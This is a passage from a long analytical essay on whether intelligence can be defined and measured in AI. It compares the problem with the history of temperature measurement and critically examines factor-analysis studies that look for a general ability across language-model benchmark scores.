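with both temperatures counted from absolute zero. If the steam is at 150°C (423 kelvins) and the surroundings are at 20°C (293 kelvins), the limit is 1 − 293/423 = 31%, however good the engineer is. Kelly hopes for a theory of intelligence that sets similar limits, such as the energy and data that each unit of learning requires. It might tell developers whether today's language models get 1% or 90% of what is physically possible out of a chip.

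Kelly concedes that there may be no such theory, because intelligence could turn out to be as messy as life. But biologists have learned an enormous amount about cells and DNA even though they still disagree about how to define life. AI could likewise teach us a great deal about intelligence without giving us a definition.

Agüera y Arcas and Manyika, both executives at Google, go further in *AI Is Evolving — And Changing Our Understanding Of Intelligence*. They think AI has already changed the concept. Language models trained to predict text turned out to be able to do many other things, and Agüera y Arcas and Manyika conclude that intelligence involves predicting the future, including one's own actions, from what has happened so far. The success of these models is good evidence that learning to predict can produce a wide range of abilities, but it doesn't show that intelligence is prediction.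 Tide tables predict tides months ahead and nobody calls them intelligent, so a definition would still have to explain which predictions count and how varied they must be.

AI could help with a definition in four ways, which need different kinds of evidence:

- It can supply counterexamples. If someone claims that only a generally intelligent being could play chess well, a chess program can prove them wrong.
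- It gives researchers a new population to test. Psychologists found g in the differences between people, and researchers can look for something similar in the differences between AI systems.
- Researchers can open AI systems and alter them, to see which abilities change together. Nobody could ethically do this to a child.
- AI systems could propose and test definitions themselves.

Kelly's argument relies mainly on researchers being able to open and alter AI systems. But they can learn from altering a system only if they can measure what changed, and on this point his comparison with heat leaves out an important part of the history.

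### How scientists learned to measure temperature

The engineers who built steam engines had no theory of heat, but they had thermometers, and Carnot's limit would have been useless without them. In *Inventing Temperature* (2004), the philosopher Hasok Chang describes where thermometers came from and explains how people can measure something before they know what it is.

In 1693 the astronomer Edmond Halley complained that every workman marked thermometers by his own standard. To make readings comparable, makers needed fixed points, which are events that always happen at the same temperature. NYU's *Inventing Temperature*, a set of lecture notes on Chang's book, lists some that people tried, including melting butter, the greatest heat of summer, and the hottest water a hand could bear. But checking that butter always melts at the same temperature required a thermometer, which itself had to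 be marked using a fixed point.

People escaped this circle by starting with a cruder standard, their sense of touch. They could feel that one thing was hotter than another, and they noticed that liquid in a glass tube rose when they moved it to the hotter one. A tube without numbers, called a thermoscope, shows only which of two things is hotter, but that is enough to check whether boiling water always brings the liquid to the same mark. The thermoscope could even correct the sense of touch. Lukewarm water feels cool to a hand that has just been in hot water and warm to one that has just been in cold water, while the thermoscope gives a single reading. Chang calls this process, in which each standard builds on an earlier one and may then correct it, "epistemic iteration".

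Even establishing the boiling point of water took a lot of work. When the Royal Society of London set up a committee on thermometers in 1776, the best instruments differed by several degrees Fahrenheit on the boiling point, as Granados Mateo recounts in *How scientists made temperature measurable*. Around the same time, Jean-André De Luc, a natural philosopher from Geneva, spent four weeks shaking a flask of water to get the air out. The water then reached 112.2°C before it boiled, explosively. Scientists eventually used the steam above boiling water, at a standard pressure, as the reference point. This works only because ordinary air is dusty, since steam in dust-free air can cool below its usual temperature without condensing.

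The fixed points did not establish how to measure the temperatures between them. Suppose that three thermometers all read 0 in melting ice and 100 in steam, with evenly spaced marks in between. When the mercury thermometer reads 50, the alcohol one reads 44 and the water one reads 26. To find out which is right, a scientist would need to know how each liquid expands as it warms, but measuring that would require a correct thermometer.

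De Luc mixed hot and cold water in known amounts and calculated the temperature that should result. At a calculated 40 degrees, mercury read 38.6, the closest of seven liquids, and alcohol read 33.7. But he assumed that water needs the same amount of heat to warm by each degree, which the chemist John Dalton disputed.

In the 1840s the French physicist Victor Regnault tried a more modest test that did not depend on a theory of heat. He checked whether thermometers of the same type agreed with one another, reasoning that a thing can't have two temperatures at once, so a type of instrument that gives two readings can't be trusted. Mercury thermometers failed, because at about 350°C one made of crystal read 360.5 and one made of ordinary glass read 354. Thermometers containing air at different densities stayed within 0.3 degrees of each other up to about 340°C, according to figures reproduced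 in NYU's notes. Passing the test did not prove that air thermometers were right, because a thermometer filled with another gas disagreed with them by up to 3 degrees.

A definition of temperature that did not depend on any particular substance came last. William Thomson, later Lord Kelvin, based it on Carnot's theory of engines. In its final form, the ratio of two temperatures equals the ratio of the heat an ideal engine takes in at the higher temperature to the heat it gives off at the lower one. If the engine takes in 400 units and gives off 300, the temperatures are in the ratio 4 to 3.

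This history supports Kelly on one point, since the study of engines did lead to a definition of temperature. But by then scientists had been improving thermometers for well over a century. AI developers have built remarkable systems, but their tests of intelligence are still at roughly the same stage as the thermometers Halley complained about.

### What would play the same parts for intelligence

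Each step in the history of temperature has a rough counterpart in the study of intelligence:

| Temperature | Intelligence | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Feeling that one thing is hotter than another | Judging that one person or system is cleverer than another | Agreement about machines with uneven abilities |
| Fixed points | Reference tasks of known difficulty | Tasks that are equally hard for people and for different kinds of machine |
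| Thermoscopes | Benchmarks that rank systems | Rankings that stay the same when the tasks change |
| Regnault's test | Separate tests of the same ability that agree | Regular checks of this kind on AI systems |
| Kelvin's definition | A theory that predicts what a system will be able to do | Any such theory |

In *Toward a Metrology for Artificial Intelligence*, Mathew, Wang and colleagues (2025) have tried to find fixed points. In their Game of Hidden Rules, the player has to move nine pieces of different shapes and colors from a board into four buckets. A hidden rule, which might depend on shape or position, decides which moves the game accepts. The pieces start in different places each time, so the player can't succeed by copying earlier moves. Researchers could rate a rule by the number of examples a typical person needs to learn it, then use a few well-studied rules as reference points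 for both people and machines.

However, a rule's difficulty may depend on who is learning it, as it did with the ARC-AGI-1 puzzles. Boiling water was a similarly unreliable reference point until scientists understood the effects of pressure and dissolved air. Researchers might likewise learn what makes a task hard for each kind of system and correct for it. Mathew and colleagues also expect rules to be difficult in several ways, so even good reference tasks might not fit on a single scale of difficulty.

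Tests for people do fairly well by Regnault's standard, since the general factors from varied batteries agree closely, though this doesn't show that they measure a single ability. Tests for AI systems do worse. GPT-6 Astra's score on ARC-AGI-3 depended heavily on the software around it. This looks like the disagreement between mercury thermometers made with different glass, except that the software may change what the system can do, while the glass doesn't change how hot the water is. A staff member of METR, an organization that tests AI systems, raises the same problem in *on inventing temperature and the realness of properties*.

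Temperature is also a single number that predicts which way heat will flow between any two objects. This works because objects left in contact end up equally hot, and two objects that are each as hot as a third are as hot as each other. Nobody has found anything similar for intelligence, so rankings still depend on how the tasks are weighted. The METR post gives the example of two models, one better at writing Python code and the other at translating Latin into English.

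The psychologist Joel Michell raises the more general doubt that some things that come in degrees may have only an order, even though temperature turned out to be a quantity. Larroulet Philippi replies in *Is Quantitative Measurement in the Human Sciences Doomed?* that this doesn't refute psychologists who regard an ability as a hidden cause of test scores, since they can propose that the cause is a quantity and test the proposal. But he thinks few of them have theories exact enough to test.

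Larroulet Philippi considers earthquakes a better model than heat. Early scales rated an earthquake by a mixture of its effects, such as panic, fallen plaster and cracks in the ground, much as an intelligence test adds up different kinds of question. In 1935 Charles Richter picked a single effect, the largest swing of the needle on one type of seismometer, and corrected it for distance. He assumed that the remaining variation came from some underlying size of the earthquake. This assumption could have proved false, because it implied that readings from different places should yield the same magnitude for the same earthquake. The scale at first covered only Southern California, and seismologists had to revise it as they learned more.

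An AI researcher could follow Richter by choosing one narrow ability, stating exactly what should affect the score, and checking whether different tests then agree. This would be slow and might produce several good measures with no reason to combine them. *Measure Development and the Hermeneutic Task* raises a further doubt by arguing that people can standardize the meaning of temperature but not that of quality of life. Intelligence is more like quality of life if Gallie's account of contested concepts fits it.

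### Machines that passed the old tests

Counterexamples to definitions of intelligence can be found without an instrument for measuring it, and AI began supplying them decades ago. In 1950, the mathematician Alan Turing proposed replacing the question "Can machines think?" with a game. A judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine, and the machine passes if judges can't reliably tell which is which.

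Konigsberg (2026), in *Beyond Behavior*, argues that Turing both simplified the question and decided that the evidence would be outward behavior. Konigsberg thinks this decision has held back AI research for seven decades. It does limit what we can learn from a machine passing Turing's test. A pass shows that something other than a person can hold such a conversation, but not how the machine does it or whether people do it the same way.

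Chess was another famous test. In the 1979 book *Gödel, Escher, Bach*, the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter guessed that any program able to beat everyone at chess would have to be generally intelligent, and might refuse a game because it was bored and wanted to talk about poetry. Deep Blue, which beat the world champion in 1997, could only play chess.

Scientific American's *Each Time AI Gets Smarter, We Change the Definition of Intelligence* describes later milestones. In 2015 a program exceeded the estimated human level at classifying objects in pictures. By 2017 AlphaGo had beaten the world's best players of Go, a more complex game than chess. GPT-4 later scored in the top tenth on a simulated bar exam, and in 2025 GPT-4.5 passed the Turing test, with little news coverage.

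Many people conclude that critics keep changing the standard for intelligence. Hofstadter came to argue that whenever machines acquire an ability that once seemed uniquely human, we downgrade it to something mechanical to keep our special status. Agüera y Arcas and Manyika think AGI may already be here by the earlier standard. A friend of the Scientific American writer argued that if we could show today's AI to people in 1995, most of them would call its intelligence humanlike.

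The other reading is that critics learned something about the tasks. *Foundations of Intelligence in Natural and Artificial Systems* (Millhouse, Moses and Mitchell, 2021) cites Marvin Minsky's observation that we overrate the intelligence needed for tasks that take conscious effort and underrate what we do without thinking. People assumed that chess needed more intelligence than recognizing a face because it feels harder, but programs mastered chess long before they could recognize faces well. Playing chess superbly is still quite good evidence of a person's ability to learn, because a person has to learn the game, but it is not good evidence of that ability in a program built for chess.

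Both readings can be right, about different critics or different tasks. To tell them apart, we can ask whether critics who dropped a test could name an ability that the test was supposed to indicate and the machine plainly lacked. They could with Deep Blue, because it was useless at everything except chess. This is harder with language models, because a system that converses well can usually also write programs, translate and explain physics. Critics who still reject conversation as a sign of intelligence need to name another ability that the models lack, and continue to count it as a sign of intelligence if a later model acquires it.

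Some critics rejected the Turing test long before any machine passed it. The most famous, John Searle, argued in 1980 that a person could follow rules for answering questions in Chinese without understanding a word. Even if Searle was wrong, he didn't change the standard after a machine had met it.

Counterexamples have mostly shown that one ability after another can exist without the rest of human intelligence, but we can't learn from them which part of an old idea to give up. After Deep Blue's victory, someone who had believed that chess required general intelligence could decide that chess was a poor sign of it or that Deep Blue was intelligent in a narrow way, and the match gave no reason to prefer either conclusion.

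The definition of AGI now has legal consequences. Under an October 2025 agreement, Microsoft keeps certain rights to OpenAI's technology until OpenAI declares that it has reached AGI, and a panel of experts has to verify the declaration. OpenAI's charter defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at "most economically valuable work". This definition at least specifies a kind of evidence in advance, though the panel would still have to decide what counts as "most".

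### Whether language models are a second example

Kelly's microscope is useful only if it shows us something that people did not put there. Language models learn from vast amounts of human writing, so a model that reasons as people do may have picked up the pattern from us. The resemblance would then reveal little about what intelligence has to be like. The METR post makes a similar point about measurement in general, prompted by comments from the AI model Claude Opus 4.5: if two instruments give the same result, that is better evidence that they are measuring something real when their designs are very different.

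Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, warns of a different problem, that a model can give humanlike answers without reaching them the way humans do. Quanta Magazine's *Are We Thinking Correctly About AI Intelligence?* (2026) reports her view that AI is a kind of "alien intelligence" and that we lack adequate methods for measuring it. She would borrow methods from psychologists who study babies and animals, because they also can't assume that humanlike behavior reflects humanlike thinking.

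Her favorite cautionary example is Clever Hans, a German horse that seemed to do arithmetic by tapping a hoof. In 1904 an official study judged his abilities genuine. Three years later the psychologist Oskar Pfungst found that Hans failed when the questioner didn't know the answer or when Hans couldn't see the questioner's face. Hans had been reading tiny changes of expression that people made without knowing it.

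In *On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines (and Other "Alien" Intelligences)*, Mitchell describes similar checks on AI. In one kind of puzzle, abc changes to abd, and the solver has to change pqrs in the same way. She and Martha Lewis tested people and several GPT models on versions with a scrambled alphabet or with symbols in place of letters. People did about as well as on the original puzzles, but the models did much worse. In another experiment, her group gave three reasoning models simplified ARC puzzles and asked them to state the rule as well as draw the answer. When the models answered correctly, they stated the intended rule about 70% of the time, compared with about 90% for people.

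Newer models may well do better on both tests. But a high score on the original puzzles could not have revealed either difference, which is a good reason to run control experiments before drawing conclusions about intelligence from benchmarks. Checking a result this way can take years. In 2007 researchers reported that babies prefer a puppet that helps another up a hill. Five years later a second group suggested that the babies just liked to see the climber bounce at the top, and in 2024 a repeat of the original study across 37 laboratories found no clear preference.

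Mitchell also thinks task scores leave too much out. In the Santa Fe Institute's *Looking at AGI through the lens of natural intelligence* (2026), she says that cognitive scientists see intelligence as much broader than solving tasks, and that it includes learning quickly from other people and working out how tasks fit together. This is a fair criticism of narrow benchmarks, though researchers could turn some of these abilities into tasks too.

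Training language models on human text weakens the counterexamples they provide much less than it weakens general claims about intelligence. If someone claims that nobody could discuss cooking sensibly without ever having tasted food, a language model that can do so is a counterexample, wherever it learned about food. The source of the text matters more when researchers find the same pattern in people and models and infer that every intelligent system must have it.

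Some artificial systems depend less on human examples. In 2017 Google DeepMind's AlphaZero learned chess and Go by playing against itself, with no human games to copy, but it could play only a few board games. Agüera y Arcas and Manyika describe an experiment that begins with even less, a "soup" of random 64-byte strings. A computer repeatedly picks two strings, joins them, runs the result as a program and separates them again. After a few million rounds, strings that copy themselves appear, although nobody wrote them. This is a striking result about how something like life could begin, but the strings are a long way from intelligence. So far, the artificial systems with the widest abilities are those that have learned the most from us.

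### Progress without a definition

The people building AI may not need a definition of intelligence. John Vastola's *What is intelligence?* (2025) describes a talk in which the AI researcher Jascha Sohl-Dickstein argued that we can see AI improving without one, and compared AI with flight. Between 1903 and 1905, the Wright brothers went from flights of a few hundred feet to flights of many miles without having to define flying. About ten years later, armies were using airplanes in a world war, even though people could have argued that a clumsy machine that couldn't land like a bird wasn't really flying.

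Vastola finds this reasonable but still thinks a rough definition helps, because trying to write one forces people to decide what they are looking for. The comparison with planes, like the earlier one with self-driving cars, relies on measures everyone accepts, such as how far a plane flies and how long it stays up.

The Wrights measured more than distance. After their 1901 glider performed badly, they no longer trusted the published figures for lift, so they built a small wind tunnel and tested about 200 wing shapes themselves. They did not need a definition of flight because they had found something more specific to measure. AI researchers might similarly measure how fast a system learns a new rule or how much it can keep track of at once, without claiming that either is intelligence.

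Flight also supports Kelly more than it supports people who think definitions are a waste of time. The theory of lift that engineers developed for airplanes applies to a gliding albatross too, though the two look very different. Nobody yet knows whether brains and AI systems share a comparable principle.

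## Whether AI systems share one general ability

Researchers look for g in AI systems by treating each model as a test-taker and each benchmark as a test, then analyzing the scores for patterns, as Spearman did with the schoolboys' examination ranks.

AI benchmarks also show a positive manifold. *Benchmark correlations*, by Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks progress in AI, reports a median correlation of 0.73 between model rankings on different benchmarks. The median is 0.79 for two benchmarks of the same kind, such as two coding tests, and 0.68 for two of different kinds. A model's rank in coding therefore predicts its rank in mathematics almost as well as another mathematics test would. Mental tests for people correlate less strongly, at about 0.45 to 0.50.

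### One factor, three or eight

Researchers disagree about how many factors underlie these correlations. In 2023 Ryan Burnell and colleagues analyzed the scores of 29 language models on 27 tasks and found three factors, which they interpreted as reasoning, comprehension and core language modeling. A year later David Ilić and Gilles Gignac analyzed 591 models on 12 tests and found one dominant general factor. They used confirmatory factor analysis, which tests how well a structure specified in advance reproduces the correlations. According to Krakauer, the general factor accounted for about 66% of the variance.

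Ilić and Gignac thought "achievement" described this factor better than "intelligence", because the tests seemed to measure crystallized ability, the use of what one has already learned, with little sign of fluid ability. Gignac and Szodorai make the same distinction for people. A language model trained on much of the internet has already learned from material relevant to most of the tests it is given.

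Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* analyzes the scores behind Epoch's index of AI capabilities, which combines 39 benchmarks. Many scores were missing, so Epoch filled the gaps with estimates from similar cases. The first principal component captures about half of the variance and gives every benchmark a positive weight. The second is barely larger than chance would produce. Models score high on it if they are good at long computer tasks but relatively weak at vision and advanced mathematics. The five highest-scoring models are all versions of Anthropic's Claude, hence the name "Claudiness", and the five lowest are all OpenAI models.

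*A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh, 2026) analyzed 156 models on 10 benchmarks and found that one factor explained 75% of the variance in scores. Every benchmark had a correlation above 0.76 with that factor. By contrast, *One Capability or Many?* (Zhu, 2026) reports that Aviya Maimon and colleagues found eight factors among 60 models on 44 benchmarks.

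| Study | Models | Tests | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Burnell and colleagues | 29 | 27 | Three factors |
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 | 12 | One general factor, 66% |
| Maimon and colleagues | 60 | 44 | Eight factors |
| Epoch AI | Those with at least 8 scores | Up to 39 | First component about 50%, weak second |
| Haznitrama and colleagues | 156 | 10 | One factor, 75% |
| Krakauer | 19 | 5 | First component 90% |
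| Zhu | 96 | 12 | First component 79% |

The percentages are not strictly comparable, because some come from principal components and others from factor analysis, which usually gives lower figures.

Part of the disagreement about the number of factors comes from the rule for when to stop counting. Maimon and colleagues used the Kaiser rule, which keeps every component that captures more variance than a single test has. This rule is lenient when there are many tests and few models. If 60 models took 44 unrelated tests, more than a dozen components would pass by chance. Zhu used parallel analysis, as did Haznitrama and colleagues. It is stricter because it keeps a component only if it is larger than those produced by random data with the same number of models and tests.

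Another reason for the conflicting results, according to the *ADELE technical blog*, is that these studies covered too narrow a range of abilities. Psychologists took decades to assemble a wide enough range for people, and AI may need a different one.

The counts also conflict less than they seem to. Carroll's model of human abilities has one general factor and many narrower ones, and AI models could be similar. *AI Cartography* (Hardy, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) compared six possible structures using the answers of over 4,000 models on the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking. The preferred structure has a general factor plus a separate factor for each of the six benchmarks. Its predictions of held-back answers scored 0.95, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. A general factor alone scored 0.90. Six unrelated factors alone also scored 0.95, but they can't explain why the benchmarks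 correlate with one another.

### Krakauer's rise and fall of a general factor

Krakauer asks whether the general factor has changed as AI has developed. The data are published scores on 14 benchmarks for 39 models released between February 2019 and December 2025. More than half of the possible scores are missing, because early models predate the newer benchmarks and developers stop reporting the older ones.

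Only 19 models have scores on all five of the main benchmarks, which cover exam questions in many subjects (MMLU), school arithmetic (GSM8K), competition mathematics (MATH), short computer programs (HumanEval) and graduate-level science (GPQA Diamond). Among these models, the first component weights the five benchmarks almost equally and accounts for 90% of the variance. Krakauer gives 40–60% as typical for people.

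To find out how large the eigenvalues could be by chance, Krakauer shuffled the scores within each benchmark 10,000 times. The first component of the real data has an eigenvalue of 4.50, while only one shuffled table in 20 had a first eigenvalue above 2.06. The second component has an eigenvalue of 0.35, far below the corresponding threshold of 1.48, so these data provide no evidence of a second factor.

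Much of the first component reflects progress over time. Later models are better at nearly everything, and release date alone accounts for between 47% of the differences in scores (on GSM8K) and 72% (on GPQA Diamond). Suppose that date accounted for 60% on each of the five benchmarks and the scores had nothing else in common. Every pair of benchmarks would then correlate at 0.6, and the first component would capture

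(1 + 4 × 0.6) / 5 = 68%

of the variance. A psychologist who tested a group ranging from five-year-olds to adults would find a very large general factor for the same reason. Spearman adjusted the schoolboys' ranks for age, and Krakauer does something similar by subtracting from each score the value that a straight line through time predicts. The correlations are all still positive, with an average of 0.71 instead of 0.82, and the first component captures 77%.

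So steady progress is not the whole explanation. But if progress on several benchmarks sped up at about the same time, a straight-line trend would not account for the extra improvement, which would still look like a shared ability. Models released in the same month can also differ greatly in size and cost.

The "fall" in Krakauer's title, *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, comes from splitting the models into four periods. To have enough models in each one, Krakauer drops GPQA Diamond and uses the other four benchmarks:

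| Period | Models | Average correlation | First component |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2019 to February 2023 | 3 | 0.72 | 79% |
| March 2023 to March 2024 | 8 | 0.90 | 92% |
| April to September 2024 | 7 | 0.73 | 80% |
| September 2024 to 2025 | 4 | 0.43 | 64% |

Krakauer's explanation is that developers at first all built larger models and trained them on more data, so all abilities improved together. Developers then began to specialize, some in coding models and others in reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek R1. In the last period, the first component was only 1.8 times as large as the second. The second component seemed to separate long chains of reasoning from recall of knowledge.

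The last figure can't support this explanation, because it comes from four models. If four models took four unrelated benchmarks, the first component would still capture about 60% of the variance on average, because scores from so few models often correlate by chance. Krakauer acknowledges in the appendix that no significance test is possible for this period.

The earlier fall, from 92% to 80%, is less fragile. On all five benchmarks, with seven models in each period, the first component's share still falls, from 92% to 77%. Krakauer also tested whether the general factor changed over time and found a change in early 2024 that would arise by chance less than once in 200 times. But the test adds models one at a time, so each sample contains nearly all of the previous one, and Krakauer warns that a gradual trend can look like a change of structure.

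There is also a simpler explanation for the fall. Average scores on the five benchmarks rose from 59% to 80% between these two periods, and when most models score near the top of a test, they can't differ much. Suppose that each score is the sum of a general ability and something peculiar to the test, and that the peculiar part always has a variance of 1. The last two columns follow from the variance of the general ability:

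| Variance of general ability | Correlation between tests | First component of four tests |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | 0.90 | 92.5% |
| 3 | 0.75 | 81% |
| 1 | 0.50 | 62.5% |

These figures are very close to Krakauer's 92%, 80% and 64%, yet in this example the models become more alike without their abilities becoming more specialized. To tell the two explanations apart, a researcher would need harder tests on which the models' scores still vary widely.

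Krakauer has two further arguments for growing specialization. For one of them, Krakauer subtracts the general factor from the benchmark scores and correlates what remains. Seven of the ten correlations are then negative, and the average is −0.24, from which Krakauer infers that models gain some skills partly at the expense of others. But the subtraction produces negative correlations by itself. When all five benchmarks have equal weight, each model's five remainders add up to zero, so some must be negative if others are positive. If the remainders vary by similar amounts, their correlations must average about −0.25, which is almost exactly what Krakauer found.

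Some pairs of benchmarks still correlate positively. Competition mathematics correlates with graduate-level science at 0.59, and school arithmetic with programming at 0.53, so the benchmarks may fall into two groups. The groups aren't very stable, though. The correlation between competition mathematics and graduate-level science fell from 0.92 in the second period to 0.13 in the third, again with seven models in each.

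The other argument is that the general factor "rotated", meaning that its weights on the benchmarks changed, when the model DeepSeek V3 entered the sample. The rotation was 6.4 degrees. Two sets of weights that close would give each model nearly the same general score, with a correlation above 0.99 between the two sets of scores. Removing DeepSeek V3 from the full sample moves the weights by 5.6 degrees, so most of the change seems to come from that one unusual model.

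Krakauer's results are better evidence that a general factor exists than that it has declined. The models from April to September 2024 were released too close together for progress over time to explain much of the shared variation in their scores. The first component still explains 77% of the variance across the five benchmarks, well above the level that shuffled scores reach only 5% of the time.

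Models now often work with search engines and programs that run code, but most of the benchmarks test them without these tools. Krakauer compares this to testing literate people while forbidding them to write. If future studies of this kind find a general factor in scores without tools, it may not describe the systems people actually use.

### Size, copies and the choice of tests

Differences in model size can produce a general factor even among models of the same age, because larger models usually do better on most tests. Developers measure size by the number of parameters, the values adjusted during training. In Ilić and Gignac's sample, the general factor correlated with the number of parameters at about 0.6.

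Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, argues that the main factor found by ordinary factor analysis mostly reflects model size. In Open LLM Leaderboard results on a set of difficult reasoning and language tasks, one factor accounted for 72% of the variance that the tasks shared, and it closely followed the number of parameters. When Kearns subtracted the score predicted by each model's size, the average correlation between tasks fell from 0.64 to 0.48, which is about the average correlation between mental tests in people.

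Kearns proposes a "structured capabilities" model, in which an AI system's size affects several capabilities, and these in turn affect its scores. The model also allows for measurement error. It described the data better than ordinary factor analysis, and it predicted results on tasks left out of the analysis better than a rival method that summarizes AI systems by principal components.

Whether to subtract the effect of model size from the scores depends on the research question. Developers choose a model's parameter count, so they learn nothing new about what the model can do from a test that only recovers that number. But size might also cause general ability. Jensen thought the number of neurons in the brain might explain g, and a psychologist testing this idea would not start by removing the effect of neuron count from the scores. If larger models are more capable in general, subtracting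 size removes part of the ability researchers are looking for.

Large samples may also contain less information than they seem to. Hardy and colleagues point out that many entries on the Open LLM Leaderboard are slightly altered or compressed versions of a few base models, or mixtures of them. Treating each one as a separate test-taker is like counting identical twins as unrelated people. The 591 models that Ilić and Gignac analyzed came from the same leaderboard. Hardy and colleagues also found that who submitted a model accounted for about 9% of the variation in scores, more than the model's architecture did.

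Krakauer mentions two more ways benchmark scores could rise together. Language models train on overlapping collections of internet text, so a developer who gathers more text will usually get more mathematics, code and law at once. Developers also know which benchmarks people watch, and work to improve their results on all of them. Neither process requires the model to have a single ability that it uses on every test.

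The choice of models also affects how closely benchmarks agree. One benchmark in Epoch's comparison covers models from GPT-2 in 2019 to Claude Opus 4.5 in 2025, and models that far apart would rank in the same order on almost any test. Another covers only models released since December 2024, so its rankings could differ more from those on other benchmarks.

Small samples can greatly exaggerate the effect. In *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval*, Zeng and Papailiopoulos (2026) found a correlation of 0.99 between a benchmark of professional work and a benchmark of web search. Only five models had scores on both. All five were leading models at the time, and the stronger ones did better on each benchmark. Zeng and Papailiopoulos warn that such correlations reflect the sample and not a meaningful link between the two skills.

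The choice of tests can matter just as much. In *Dimensionality and Measurement Precision in HLE's Multiple-Choice Subset*, Sharma, Nadela and Matteson analyzed how 29 language models answered 428 multiple-choice questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard questions in eight subject areas. They attributed 99.8% of the shared variance to a general factor.

This figure isn't decisive, because it comes from a statistical model with only one factor and its formula approaches 100% as the number of questions grows. If each of the 428 questions correlated with the factor at 0.5, the result would still be 99.3%. Better evidence from the same study is that subject labels explained only 3.5% of the main differences in which models answered which questions correctly. Models that did well on the chemistry questions therefore had little advantage specific to chemistry, at least when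 every question had the same format.

Smaller factors depend even more on which models are sampled than the general factor does. *BenchScope* (2026) treats each task in SWE-bench Verified, a programming test, as a separate test. The first component explains 50.5% of the variance and is almost identical to the share of tasks a model solves. The second explains 3.8% and separates models specialized for code from general-purpose ones. The third and later components change with the choice of models.

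### Newer models

Two analyses from the summer of 2026 give little support to the idea that the general factor is disappearing in more recent models.

Zhu used July 6, 2026 data from a leaderboard where a single operator runs all the tests in the same way. Twelve benchmarks had enough data, including four that imitate paid work. Zhu analyzed the 96 entries with scores on all twelve. Some entries are the same model with different settings for how long it reasons. The average correlation between benchmarks was 0.79. The first component captured 79.4% of the variance, and parallel analysis supported only one factor, both before and after Zhu removed the effect of release date.

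To see how much date mattered, Zhu extracted three factors anyway and measured the largest one's share of the variance the benchmarks had in common. That share fell from 74.5% to 59.6% after the adjustment, and the drop of 14.9 points just missed the 15-point threshold Zhu had set in advance. The 95% interval, which runs from a rise of 5 points to a fall of 33, is much wider than the gap between the drop and the threshold.

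Zhu also predicted results on each of the four work benchmarks from the other eleven. A simple average of the other scores explained 77% of the differences between models, and three factors explained 81%. This suggests that the scores contain a little information beyond general ability. However, when Zhu replaced linear methods with ones based on decision trees, the average predicted better than the three factors, though the tree-based methods were less accurate overall.

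Zeng and Papailiopoulos took a similar approach with far more benchmarks. They collected 84 models' scores on 133 benchmarks from public sources, hid half of each model's known scores, and tried to predict them. Guessing each benchmark's average score was typically off by 10 or 11 points. The most accurate methods summarized the patterns in the scores with two factors, and the one they adopted was typically off by 4.6 points. After they updated the data in late August 2026 to cover 129 models and 253 benchmarks, its typical error was 4.4 points.

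The first of their factors looks like general capability, since all 133 benchmarks have weights of the same sign on it. The second mostly separates coding and long-document tasks from web searches and competition mathematics. The first component's share of the variance again depends on the sample. It is 90% among 42 models scored on the same four benchmarks, but 78% among 11 models scored on the same seven.

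### Adding people to the sample

A factor that describes how AI models differ from each other may not describe how they differ from people. *A Four Axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* (2026), from the General-Purpose AI Policy Lab, includes groups of people as test-takers alongside models up to Claude Fable 5. Most people do almost perfectly on abstract puzzles such as ARC-AGI but little better than guessing on graduate-level science questions, while many models show the opposite pattern. A single ability score cannot rank people above these models on the puzzles and below them on the science questions.

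The analysis therefore uses four abilities: fluid intelligence, scientific knowledge and reasoning, carrying out long tasks, and answering the questions in older benchmarks. These predict held-back scores much better than one ability does. But only 6% of the table has data, and repeated runs of the analysis at first produced different sets of abilities. The runs gave consistent results only after the researchers assumed that human experts are at least as good as less skilled people at everything, and that each new model in a family probably improves on the last. Both assumptions push the estimates of different abilities to rise together, so the results are weak evidence about whether the abilities really do.

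Haznitrama and colleagues adapted three psychological tests for both people and models and found other differences between them. In one test, the player searches boxes for hidden tokens and must avoid boxes already ruled out. People mostly had trouble remembering their earlier moves. The models had a full written record of theirs, but many still failed to use it properly. The researchers also compared which versions of the tests were hardest for people and for models. Of the ten models, only GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro had trouble with roughly the same versions as people did. For the other eight, the correlation with human difficulty was close to zero or negative.

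In the matrix test, the test-taker sees a three-by-three grid of patterns with one missing and chooses the piece that completes it. Psychologists regard such tests as a standard measure of fluid ability. Among the ten AI models, scores on the picture version had a correlation of only 0.09 with average performance on 11 ordinary benchmarks. With so few models, the true correlation could be anywhere from about −0.57 to 0.68. A larger sample would help show whether a test that measures general ability well in people also does so in machines.

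### One deep ability or many improved together

Most of these studies find a strong general factor, and neither progress over time nor model size seems to explain all of it. Epoch AI describes two possible causes, which it calls "deep" and "contingent".

In the deep world, one underlying ability determines how well a model does on tasks that look unrelated. Developers can improve a model only by raising this ability, which makes the model better at everything. In the contingent world, there are many separate abilities, and work on one does nothing for the others, but developers pay to improve all of them at once because customers want models that can do many things.

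AI has supported different answers at different times. AlphaGo was superhuman at Go and could do nothing else, as we would expect if general ability were only a contingent feature of intelligence. Early large language models looked more like evidence that it is a deep feature, because training them to predict ordinary web text made them better than specialized programs at many language tasks.

Correlations between benchmark scores can't show whether AI models have one general ability or many skills that were trained separately. Suppose that a model's score on each benchmark is B plus an amount that varies independently from one benchmark to the next. B could be the model's general ability, or it could be the developer's budget, which pays for separate training in coding, mathematics and everything else. If B accounts for 80% of the variance in every score, all the benchmarks correlate at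 0.8 in either case, and factor analysis gives the same results. Testing more models on more benchmarks would measure B more precisely but wouldn't show which of the two it is. Thomson's model raised the same difficulty for g in people.

Epoch takes Claudiness as slight evidence for the contingent world. Anthropic had concentrated on making Claude good at programming and long computer tasks, and the resulting models were not exceptional at advanced mathematics. If one general ability determined performance on every task, they should have improved as much at mathematics. Zeng and Papailiopoulos likewise cite research that connects their second factor to how much a model has been trained on the kind of task in a benchmark.

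But these second factors are small, and a deep world could have them too. A general ability might account for most of a system's performance while practice improves its results on particular tasks, just as people can have special talents in addition to g. Pure versions of either world are probably wrong, so it is more useful to ask how much of an improvement in one ability carries over to others.

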